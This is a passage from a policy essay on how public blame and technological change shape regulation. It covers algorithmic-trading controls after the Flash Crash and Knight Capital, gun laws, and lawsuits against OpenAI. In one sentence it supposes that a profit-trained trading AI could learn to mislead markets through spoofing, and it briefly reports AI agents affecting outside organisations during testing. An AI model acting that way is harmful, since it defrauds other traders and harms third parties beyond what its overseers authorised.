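| 2:40 to 3:00 | Many firms stop trading individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program's instructions made the fall worse. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the high-speed firms began passing contracts back and forth, trading volume jumped, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. It finished in about 20 minutes, while the same company had once taken more than five hours over a sale of that size.

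People disputed who was to blame for the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) saw "no one culprit". Much of the damage came from firms' programs reacting to each other, so every firm could have kept its orders within sensible limits and still contributed to the crash. Duties on individual firms are better suited to stopping one firm's error than to preventing such interactions.

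### The American Market Access Rule

The SEC was already working on such duties. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, sometimes without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) proposed a rule against this in January, more than three months before the crash, and the SEC adopted the final version in November.

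The rule in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to any broker or dealer that has direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, or gives a customer such access. It does not mention algorithms, so the same duties apply whether a program or a person enters the orders.

If a broker allows a hedge fund to have at most $50 million at stake and the fund has already used $45 million, the broker's system must reject an order from the fund to buy another $8 million of shares. The system must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, such as an offer of $200 for a $20 share, and orders that look like duplicates. It checks whether the law bars the customer from trading those shares and whether the account has permission to use the system. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade.

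The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so the hedge fund cannot switch them off. A broker can hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but the broker handing them over remains responsible for them. At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

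Each broker, not the SEC, chooses the "appropriate" limits for its business, so faster computers do not make the rule obsolete as they did the 56-bit key. But a broker can choose badly, and an outsider may not find out until something goes wrong.

### The European regulation, RTS 6

The EU's Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It overlaps with much of the American rule but specifies more of the steps.

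A firm must test a new algorithm, or a substantial update to an existing one, before using it. It must run the tests away from its live systems and check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. A person chosen by senior management must approve the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on how many securities the algorithm may trade, the value and number of its orders, and how many exchanges it may use. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

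Once the algorithm is running, each order must pass limits on price, value and volume. Another limit applies to the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange, and a further control disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a member of staff turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor trading in real time, with alerts required within five seconds. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders, though it cannot reverse completed trades.

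Every year the firm assesses its own compliance. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. The firm also stress-tests its systems at twice their peak load from the past six months, so if the peak was 10 million messages, it has to show that the systems can cope with 20 million.

The European Commission's text gives a firm that buys its software the same duties as one that writes its own. Supervisors can therefore act against the firm without first working out whether it or the vendor caused a failure.

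### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight Capital wrote new code for its order router, which split parent orders into child orders and sent them out. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it used the same software switch. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

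In late July a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a colleague to check the work, and nobody noticed the error. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. With no working counter, an order for 1,000 shares could set off purchases without end.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Staff then looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

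In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Brokers had been subject to the Market Access Rule since July 2011, and the SEC had postponed some of its requirements only until that November. The SEC found that Knight had breached nearly every part of it:

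| Knight's failure | Duty it breached |
|---|---|
| It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Block erroneous and duplicate orders |
| It did not link a firm-wide capital limit to the system that sent orders | Block orders above the limit |
| It had no second check of new code and no instructions for emergencies | Manage the risks of market access |
| Its written description of its controls was incomplete | Keep an adequate written description |
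| Its reviews never considered that the router might malfunction | Review the controls regularly |
| Its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply | Certify that the controls comply |

Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed that limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them.

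The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was under 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm, so a lack of financial incentive does not explain why Knight was careless. Its compliance department had reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data in the live market, and it fixed only that problem.

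The SEC thought a simple second check of the new code could have prevented Knight's losses. The American rule requires such a check only as part of the general duty to manage risk, but RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted four years after the losses, explicitly requires approval of new code and a review of every material change. ESMA's 2026 guidance also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, which would have stopped Knight's Power Peg code. The case shows that a well-designed duty can still fail if a firm misjudges its own systems. We can't tell from it how many errors the rule has prevented, because blocked orders are rarely reported publicly.

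### Message rates, source code and price limits

Regulators have also tried rules that depend on how fast a program trades or what its code contains. The EU defines high-frequency trading partly by counting messages (new orders, changes and cancellations). A firm meets that part of the definition if it averages at least two messages a second in one security on an exchange, or four a second across all securities on that exchange. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, two a second is 61,200 messages. The firm must also use equipment built to minimise delays and have a system that initiates orders without human involvement.

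A firm that meets the definition needs a licence even if it trades only its own money, and must keep more detailed records of its orders. It could avoid these duties by sending fewer messages. But the message thresholds matter less than key lengths did in encryption regulation, because a licensed firm below them still has to follow RTS 6's requirements on testing, order limits and the kill function.

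In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required certain futures traders to register, test their algorithms and keep their source code available for the CFTC and the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that their code was a valuable secret and that the government might leak it. In 2016 the CFTC proposed that its commissioners approve each request for code, but it still did not require a subpoena. It withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and later that year adopted general principles that require futures exchanges to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.

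Access to source code would have helped investigators reconstruct a failure, but it is a limited way to prevent one. An inspector who read only Knight's new code might have found nothing wrong, because the fault came from old code on a server that the technician had missed.

Price limits, which halt trading when prices move too far, have lasted better. They apply whoever is trading and whatever software they use. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but in 2010 the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, so the fall of about 9% on 6 May did not trigger it. Under new limits that took effect in 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020.

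Regulators also approved price bands for individual shares, based on the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses. The bands are meant to prevent the absurd prices seen in the Flash Crash, but the pauses can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015 the bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that trade like shares, which made it harder for investors to work out what those funds were worth. The exchanges kept the system but adjusted it.

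### Registering designers and licensing firms

In the United States, some duties apply to the people who write the algorithms. Employees of firms that belong to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, must register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm. Registering normally means passing an exam. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page lists a 2016 notice on this requirement. It doesn't cover an outside vendor's programmers, but the broker that uses their software must still supervise it.

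Germany started by regulating trading firms. Its High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required firms that traded their own money at high speed to get a licence, which many had not needed before. It also required traders to mark orders generated by an algorithm so that supervisors could trace them.

### Fees and taxes on orders

Governments can also make rapid trading more expensive. In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging brokers for surveillance according to how many messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan compared trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange shortly before and after the change. Messages fell by about 30%, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%, which made trading more expensive for other investors.

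The likely reason is that many of the traders who sent the most messages were market makers. They revise their prices whenever the market moves, so that nobody can trade with them at an outdated price. If each revision costs money, they revise less often and protect themselves by setting a wider gap between their buying and selling prices.

In August 2012 France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in large French companies, and a much smaller one on orders that high-speed traders cancelled or changed. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann compared the taxed shares with untaxed foreign shares on the same group of exchanges. They found that trading in the taxed shares fell and the shares became harder to buy or sell without moving the price. They found no evidence that the tax improved the market by changing who traded. The smaller tax exempted market making, so their results mostly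 concern the tax on purchases.

Both studies measured ordinary trading conditions. A fee could in principle make rare crashes less likely while raising costs on normal days, and a comparison over a short period would miss that benefit. But the Canadian result is a good reason to doubt that fewer messages make a better market.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made an input error and created one worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed.

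The trader saw warnings, but Better Regulation reports that poor design let the trader override them. Citigroup had no automatic block to reject the whole basket, and its monitoring staff were slow to react. Its controls still worked much better than Knight's. They stopped more than half the basket at once, and the trader cancelled nearly all the rest, but the $1.4 billion that went through still disturbed markets in several countries.

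The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined it £33.9 million for failings between April 2018 and May 2022. The law firm CMS's *FCA/PRA* notes that the failings included breaches of the Bank's rules on algorithmic trading. In Germany, BaFin fined Citigroup's local firm, which lacked effective trading limits and protection against erroneous orders, almost €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Banking Dive reports that the German firm had outsourced monitoring its algorithms to London but was still responsible for it.

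After the crash, ESMA and national supervisors examined how firms across the EU check orders. They found that most firms had built the required checks into their trading, but practice varied and was "not always robust". ESMA's 2026 guidance distinguishes a soft block, which warns a trader, from a hard block, which the trader cannot override. Firms must have hard blocks, and a trader must not be able to get around one by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

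### Machine-learning systems

Most of these duties apply both to hand-written programs and to machine-learning systems, which learn their strategies from data. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade their own money. All ten checked orders adequately before sending them, but some tested their algorithms against too few market conditions, and some had compliance staff who knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some did not have a good understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms. The FCA set no separate requirements for machine learning. It asked two of the firms for formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

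ESMA addressed AI more directly, telling supervisors to check how firms take account of it in their annual self-assessments. It said firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warned that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A firm that retrains its system every night therefore has to decide when the changes become material, and frequent testing costs money.

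RTS 6 already requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of a firm's algorithms. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. In its *MiFID II* note, the law firm Linklaters welcomes the "helpful clarity" of the guidance on AI in ESMA's briefing, which ESMA (2026) describes as non-binding. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class trading algorithms as high-risk, although it imposes transparency duties on developers and deployers of systems that interact directly with people.

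It can be very difficult to explain why a large neural network placed a particular order. A limit on order size works without such an explanation, because it stops any oversized order, whether a programmer or a training process produced it. Market manipulation is harder to catch with a limit, because a system trained to make money could learn to mislead other traders by placing and cancelling orders that stay within it. RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation, but the alerts need not appear until the start of the next trading day.

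## How public blame influenced the target

Public blame could help explain why some laws regulate objects and others regulate people. After most harmful events, people disagree about the cause. Someone who blames a massacre on the gunman may favour licences and background checks, while someone who blames the gun may favour a ban. Knight Capital's losses, by contrast, had a clear cause, and the SEC penalised the firm responsible.

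In the full version of this explanation, a harmful event happens and somebody tells a story about its cause. The public accepts the story and blames whoever or whatever it names. Politicians then feel pressure and pass a law aimed at that target.

### Causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone wrote the best-known account of the chain's first link, "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", in Political Science Quarterly (1989). She sorted stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result:

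| Type of story | Purposeful act? | Intended result? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | yes | yes | a gunman decides to kill |
| Inadvertent | yes | no | a dealer sells a gun without asking enough questions |
| Mechanical | no | yes | a trading program does what its designer built it to do |
| Accidental | no | no | a flood |

The Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* adds ill health as an example of a possible accident, and companies that put profit before pollution control as an example of an intentional cause. Stone argued that political groups compete over these categories. A law can't regulate accidents, so people who want one have to show that someone's choices caused the problem. The winning story then determines who must stop, pay or face punishment, and who gets the power to fix the problem.

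A plausible story is not enough to prove the whole chain. Each link needs its own evidence:

| Link | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Event to story | records of what officials, campaigners and journalists said caused it |
| Story to blame | experiments that give people different stories |
| Blame to pressure | surveys linking blame to policy views, and signs that politicians respond |
| Pressure to target | a law that matches the blamed target and was not already planned |

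### The Columbine experiment

In April 1999 two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado. *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution* (Haider-Markel and Joslyn, 2001) reports a telephone survey of 490 adults in Kansas that began within days of the shooting. Interviewers asked everyone who or what was most to blame. Before answering, a randomly chosen third heard that many people blamed weak gun laws, and another third heard that many people blamed violence in the media.

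| Main target of blame | No prompt | Gun-law prompt | Media prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents or family | 40.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Guns or weak gun control | 3.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Violence in the media | 8.8% | 6.9% | 25.9% |

One sentence from an interviewer thus made respondents five times as likely to blame guns. But the question was open-ended and came right after that sentence, which may have reminded people of a cause without changing what they believed. Parents were still the most common answer in every group.

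The researchers' figures only weakly support their conclusion that each prompt worked mainly on people whose party already favoured its message. The media prompt's estimated effect was slightly larger among Democrats than among Republicans, although the estimate for Democrats was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

In a separate experiment that spring, the researchers asked Kansans about a law allowing people to carry concealed handguns. People who heard an argument about public safety had an estimated 60% chance of strongly opposing the law, compared with 41% for those who heard one about the right to self-protection. Coppock (2017) reports a 2015 repeat in an online appendix on repeating survey experiments. It had 1,009 online participants, none of whom answered the question about blame, and the effect was about two thirds as large as in the original.

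Politicians did not follow public blame after Columbine. In the first Gallup poll, 20% of people blamed the killers' parents or family, 2% the entertainment industry and 1% guns. Democrats in Congress nevertheless blamed weak gun laws, and Republicans blamed violent entertainment. Haider-Markel and Joslyn attribute this to the proposals both parties already had for those problems; Congress had no comparable bill for bad parenting.

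### Who blames guns

The same two researchers later studied reactions to the shootings at Virginia Tech in 2007 and in Tucson in 2011. The University of Kansas's *Professor: Don't expect sweeping gun reform measures* (2012) reports that Republicans more often blamed the gunman's character and beliefs, while Democrats more often blamed outside influences, such as permissive gun laws and neglect of people with mental illness.

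Gun owners and people without guns also differ in what they blame for gun violence. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, Joslyn and Haider-Markel analysed national polls with more than 2,000 respondents in total. According to WKMS's *What Influences Attitudes Toward Gun Control Reform?* (2017), one poll asked respondents to choose the main cause of gun violence from three options. About 36% of people without guns chose the availability of guns, compared with 10% of gun owners.

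In one survey, gun owners and non-owners both rated the shooter's blame at about 9 out of 10 and the parents' at about 7. They disagreed about the availability of guns, which owners rated at 3.9 and non-owners at 6.9. People can therefore strongly blame a killer and also blame the availability of guns, but a poll that allows only one answer can't show this.

Joslyn and Haider-Markel suspect that gun owners avoid blaming guns because they value them. Owners may also know many people who have guns and have never hurt anyone. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, or show whether owning a gun changes people's beliefs or whether people with certain beliefs buy guns.

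Fear may weaken these divisions. Six days after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, the two researchers began a survey of about 1,050 adults. They estimated that 8% of the less anxious conservatives favoured new restrictions on access to guns, compared with nearly half of the most anxious. But they did not assign anxiety at random, so the anxious conservatives may have been more open to gun control before the shooting.

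*When mass shootings fail to change minds about the causes of violence* (2022) describes surveys of 1,756 people after a mass shooting in Orlando and 910 after one in El Paso. Conservatives and gun owners were more likely to believe that widespread gun ownership reduces crime. People who believed this blamed guns less and were less supportive of stricter gun laws. This pattern fits the idea that blame shapes policy views, but people could also settle on a policy first and then blame whatever justifies it.

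Newer experimental evidence supports the chain less than the Columbine study does. In autumn 2024 Anil Menon and two colleagues gave most of 3,000 American adults a description of a fictional shooting. Some also read that a Republican politician had offered condolences, blamed mental illness and criminals, or supported laws that let courts remove guns from dangerous people. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that none of these statements changed whom people blamed or which policies they supported. Reading one statement is a weak substitute for months of television coverage, but the interviewer's sentence in 1999 was no longer than these statements. Opinions on guns may have hardened since then.

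Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used national surveys from 1987 to 2018 that happened to be under way when shootings occurred. Most mass shootings raised support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but school shootings raised support for gun laws in both parties.

### From outrage to legislation

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compared American states before and after mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. In the year after a shooting, a state's legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of gun deaths, so legislators were responding to something other than the number of victims.

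The laws that passed followed party control. After a shooting, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in states with Republican legislatures. Shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions. The analysis of whether laws loosened or tightened restrictions covers only 37% of enacted laws, because the people classifying them often disagreed or found no clear direction. By design, it also misses any national response to a shooting.

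*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) examined individual votes, scoring 14,585 state legislators on gun policy and following 90 whose districts had suffered a mass shooting. On average, the legislators' positions did not measurably change. One Republican told the researchers that party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars, but the researchers could not confirm this.

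Sandy Hook is the clearest case of strong public feeling that failed to change federal law. A gunman killed 20 young children and six staff, and polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun sales. In April 2013, a proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed to proceed. Connecticut did pass a strict law, with help from the two Republicans who represented the area.

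Britain responded very differently in 1996, after a man with legally owned handguns killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane, Scotland. Parliament banned almost all private handguns the following year. The ban did not exactly match where blame had fallen, because Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised the police for letting the killer keep his firearms certificate, a failure in checking the owner. The government also tightened licensing, but the ban on the guns themselves went further than Cullen had recommended.

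### The gunmaker immunity law of 2005

In the late 1990s, American cities began suing gun manufacturers, arguing that careless distribution and marketing had created a public nuisance. According to a committee report (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), the cities wanted compensation for health care and policing, and court orders to change how companies designed and sold guns. In Stone's terms, they were replacing a story about intentional harm by criminals with one about inadvertent harm by companies.

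Congress rejected that story in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. In the Act's findings, Congress objected to lawsuits over guns that "operate as designed and intended". The Act's first stated purpose is to prohibit suits against the industry for harm "solely caused by the criminal or unlawful misuse" of guns by others (U.S. Code, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms*, 2022).

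One of the Act's exceptions lets victims sue over a defective gun, but if someone fired it in a deliberate crime, the Act treats that crime as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. Congress thus told courts to hold the shooter responsible in such cases, even if a jury might blame the gun's design.

The most contested exception applies when a manufacturer or seller knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby causes the harm. Families of Sandy Hook victims used this exception to sue Remington, which made the killer's rifle, over its advertising. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

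Mexico also sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. A federal appeals court let part of the case proceed, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers on 5 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025).

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers and that manufacturers know it. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and the manufacturers mostly sold through wholesalers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes her statement that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice whenever it fails to make an independent retailer obey the law.

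Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico was faulting the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). The exception still exists, and Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the ruling leaves room for other claims. But a plaintiff has to connect a company to a specific violation, which is much harder than persuading the public that the company shares the blame.

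The 2005 law also shows that blame can backfire. The cities' lawsuits frightened the gun industry into seeking protection from Congress, where it had strong allies.

### Who caused the Flash Crash

Investigators of the 2010 Flash Crash had records of every trade but still produced competing accounts. The official report gave the central role to a mutual fund company's automated sale of futures.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders and cancelling them before they are filled, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. On the day of the crash, Sarao's program kept large false sell orders in the market for more than two hours. The CFTC argued that these orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that preceded the crash, but he switched the program off shortly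 before the steepest fall. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, which established that he had manipulated the market but not that he had caused the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues, compares how high-speed traders behaved in the futures market on 6 May 2010 and on the three previous days. The fastest firms traded in much the same way on all four days, holding few contracts and passing them on quickly. The paper concludes that they did not start the crash. They probably made it worse, though, because they competed with slower traders for the few remaining buyers.

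These accounts are partly compatible. False orders could have left the market less able to absorb a huge sale, and fast traders could have amplified the fall. But each account suggests a different target: large investors, manipulators or high-speed firms.

The rules came too soon for a settled view of who was to blame for the crash to have guided them. The SEC approved the first pauses in individual shares in June 2010, before the full official report. Congress explicitly banned spoofing in July, nearly five years before Sarao's name became public. Work on the Market Access Rule had begun before the crash. Public alarm may still have sped regulators up.

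### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other customers.

In a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone to help the investigation, and 38% thought it should not. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 46% agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the order and 35% disagreed. The Reuters/Ipsos question mentioned Apple's concerns about hackers and future government demands, which probably explains much of the difference.

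In both polls, people were judging whether a company had a duty to help after the killings. Neither poll measured blame for the killings themselves, since hardly anyone thought Apple had caused them. The dispute therefore created pressure for a design mandate without the blame that the chain requires.

The pressure faded quickly. In March the FBI announced that an outside party had unlocked the phone, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could decide it. Two senators circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to give courts readable data, but it did not become law. The bill faced divided opinion and opposition from technology companies and security experts, and the FBI no longer needed Apple's help with that phone.

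### Food scares and the origin of COVID-19

In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. American shipments containing genetically modified soya reached Europe later that year. In 1999 Belgian authorities found dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in animal feed, chicken and eggs. By then European governments had stopped approving new genetically modified crops, and approvals did not resume until 2004.

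Genetic engineering caused none of these food scares, but the scares may have influenced the law by making people distrust officials who called food safe. This connection is less direct than the one in the proposed chain, because people blamed regulators and farming practices for the scares, while governments tightened the rules on genetic engineering.

The scares also came too late to explain why the EU chose a process trigger, which it had already adopted in a 1990 directive. The scares do help explain why governments applied the law so strictly and strengthened it in 2001. So do campaigns by environmental groups, competition with American farmers and unease about modifying nature, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

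The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In March 2020, 43% of Americans told Pew that the virus had most likely come about naturally, while 29% thought someone had made it in a laboratory, deliberately or by accident. Three years later, 66% told YouGov it had definitely or probably come from a Chinese laboratory. The questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but belief in a laboratory origin became common.

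That belief probably influenced American policy. When President Trump restricted gain-of-function research in May 2025, a White House fact sheet described laboratory incidents as the likely cause of COVID-19. The order also treated work in "countries of concern", including China, more harshly, which is consistent with blaming a laboratory in Wuhan.

This research was already a target in 2014, when officials paused some of it. The pandemic raised the stakes and added a foreign target. The policy also shows that politicians can act on a causal explanation that scientists are still debating.

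### Lobbying, jurisdiction and constitutional limits

Several of these laws can be explained without public blame. The United States loosened its encryption rules in the late 1990s under pressure from software companies, and no disaster prompted the change. Lobbying by the gun industry was also a major reason Congress passed the 2005 immunity law.

What an agency targets also depends on its statutory authority. For example, the USDA's authority over plant pests determined which modified crops it regulated. After the Las Vegas shooting, public blame of bump stocks was strong enough for a Republican administration to ban them, but the ban failed in court because it went beyond the statute.

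Constitutional limits can prevent legislators from regulating what the public blames. After school shootings, people blamed violent entertainment, which helped inspire a 2005 California law against selling violent video games to children. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 2011 for violating free speech. The Second Amendment similarly limits legislators who blame guns.

Public blame seems to explain when governments act better than it explains what they choose to regulate. The research on state legislatures fits this, since shootings led to more bills but the party in power determined the direction of the laws. Dunblane is the strongest counterexample. The British government had a parliamentary majority and faced no constitutional right to bear arms, so it had fewer obstacles to acting on public anger.

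### Whom people blame when AI causes harm

Most experiments on AI and blame use hypothetical cases in which a person is directly involved with the machine. "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) described crashes in which a human and a car shared control. When both made an error, participants blamed the human more.

A tool made by someone else can change how harshly people judge its user. In "Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists", Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

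People also blame the system itself. In a 2024 study, "It's the AI's fault, not mine", Minjoo Joo found that participants blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. They then blamed the company less if they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not if they rated each party separately. Survey designers can therefore make developers look more or less culpable by choosing the form of the question, much as pollsters did with Apple.

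If lawmakers chose whom to regulate by public blame alone, the crash and radiology results would favour duties on drivers and doctors. With a consumer chatbot, the developer usually runs the service too, and no professional stands between the company and the user. That leaves the company, the user and, for a child, the parents as possible targets.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, arguing that the company had released a dangerously designed product. OpenAI replied in court that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to his death and that he had broken its terms of use. The gun industry made much the same argument about criminals who used its guns, but OpenAI has no equivalent of that industry's 2005 immunity law.

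State governments have since taken up the case against the developer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong age-based protections and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

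State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, so the claim that OpenAI misled customers fits their powers. They may have chosen it for that reason as much as because of public opinion. The allegations in the lawsuits are still unproven, and a court may find it hard to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life.

### Liability or regulation

In autumn 2026, people disagreed about whether lawsuits could replace safety regulation. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability may be the best tool for influencing developers' decisions. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if regulators don't know which precautions work.

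Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects "perverse". A company's internal research can become evidence against it, so the threat of a lawsuit may discourage it from looking for problems. Because society depends on frontier developers to discover and understand the risks of their own models, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that they do so before harm occurs.

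In Europe, the argument is more about whether to add liability to existing regulation. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak have pointed to gaps in the law after incidents in which AI agents reportedly affected outside organisations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

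The testing incidents are difficult for both systems. The harm happened before commercial release, when there was no customer to share the blame, so the developer is the obvious target. But an outside victim still has to find out which company's agent was responsible and prove what it did. That can be slow. After the Flash Crash, prosecutors had the market's own trading records and still took almost five years to charge Sarao.

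## Which rules held up as capabilities grew

Public blame helps explain when governments wrote these rules, but how long the rules worked depended largely on later changes in the technology. The table below lists the main rules, starting with those that came under strain soonest. A rule counts as under strain from the first clear sign that new technology, or new knowledge about its risks, had made it miss dangerous cases or catch harmless ones. "At most" marks cases where the record shows only when officials or researchers responded.

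| Rule and year set | Trigger | Change that strained it | Years until strain | Tests it did badly on | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US assault-weapon features, 1994 | listed parts | makers removed parts | under 1 | under-inclusion, substitution | nothing; expired in 2004 |
| 56-bit export limit, 1996 | key length | pooled computers, then a special machine | 1 | over-inclusion, substitution | any key length, after review, in 2000 |
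| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | use of recombinant DNA | evidence of lower risk | 1 | over-inclusion | looser Guidelines from 1979 |
| 40-bit export limit, 1992 | key length | pooled computers | 3 | over-inclusion, substitution | the 56-bit limit |
| EU crop directive, 2001 | breeding method | CRISPR | 11 | over-inclusion, update lag | category 1 checks from 2028 |
| US interception law, 1994 | being a carrier | internet calls | at most 11 | under-inclusion | extension to broadband in 2005 |
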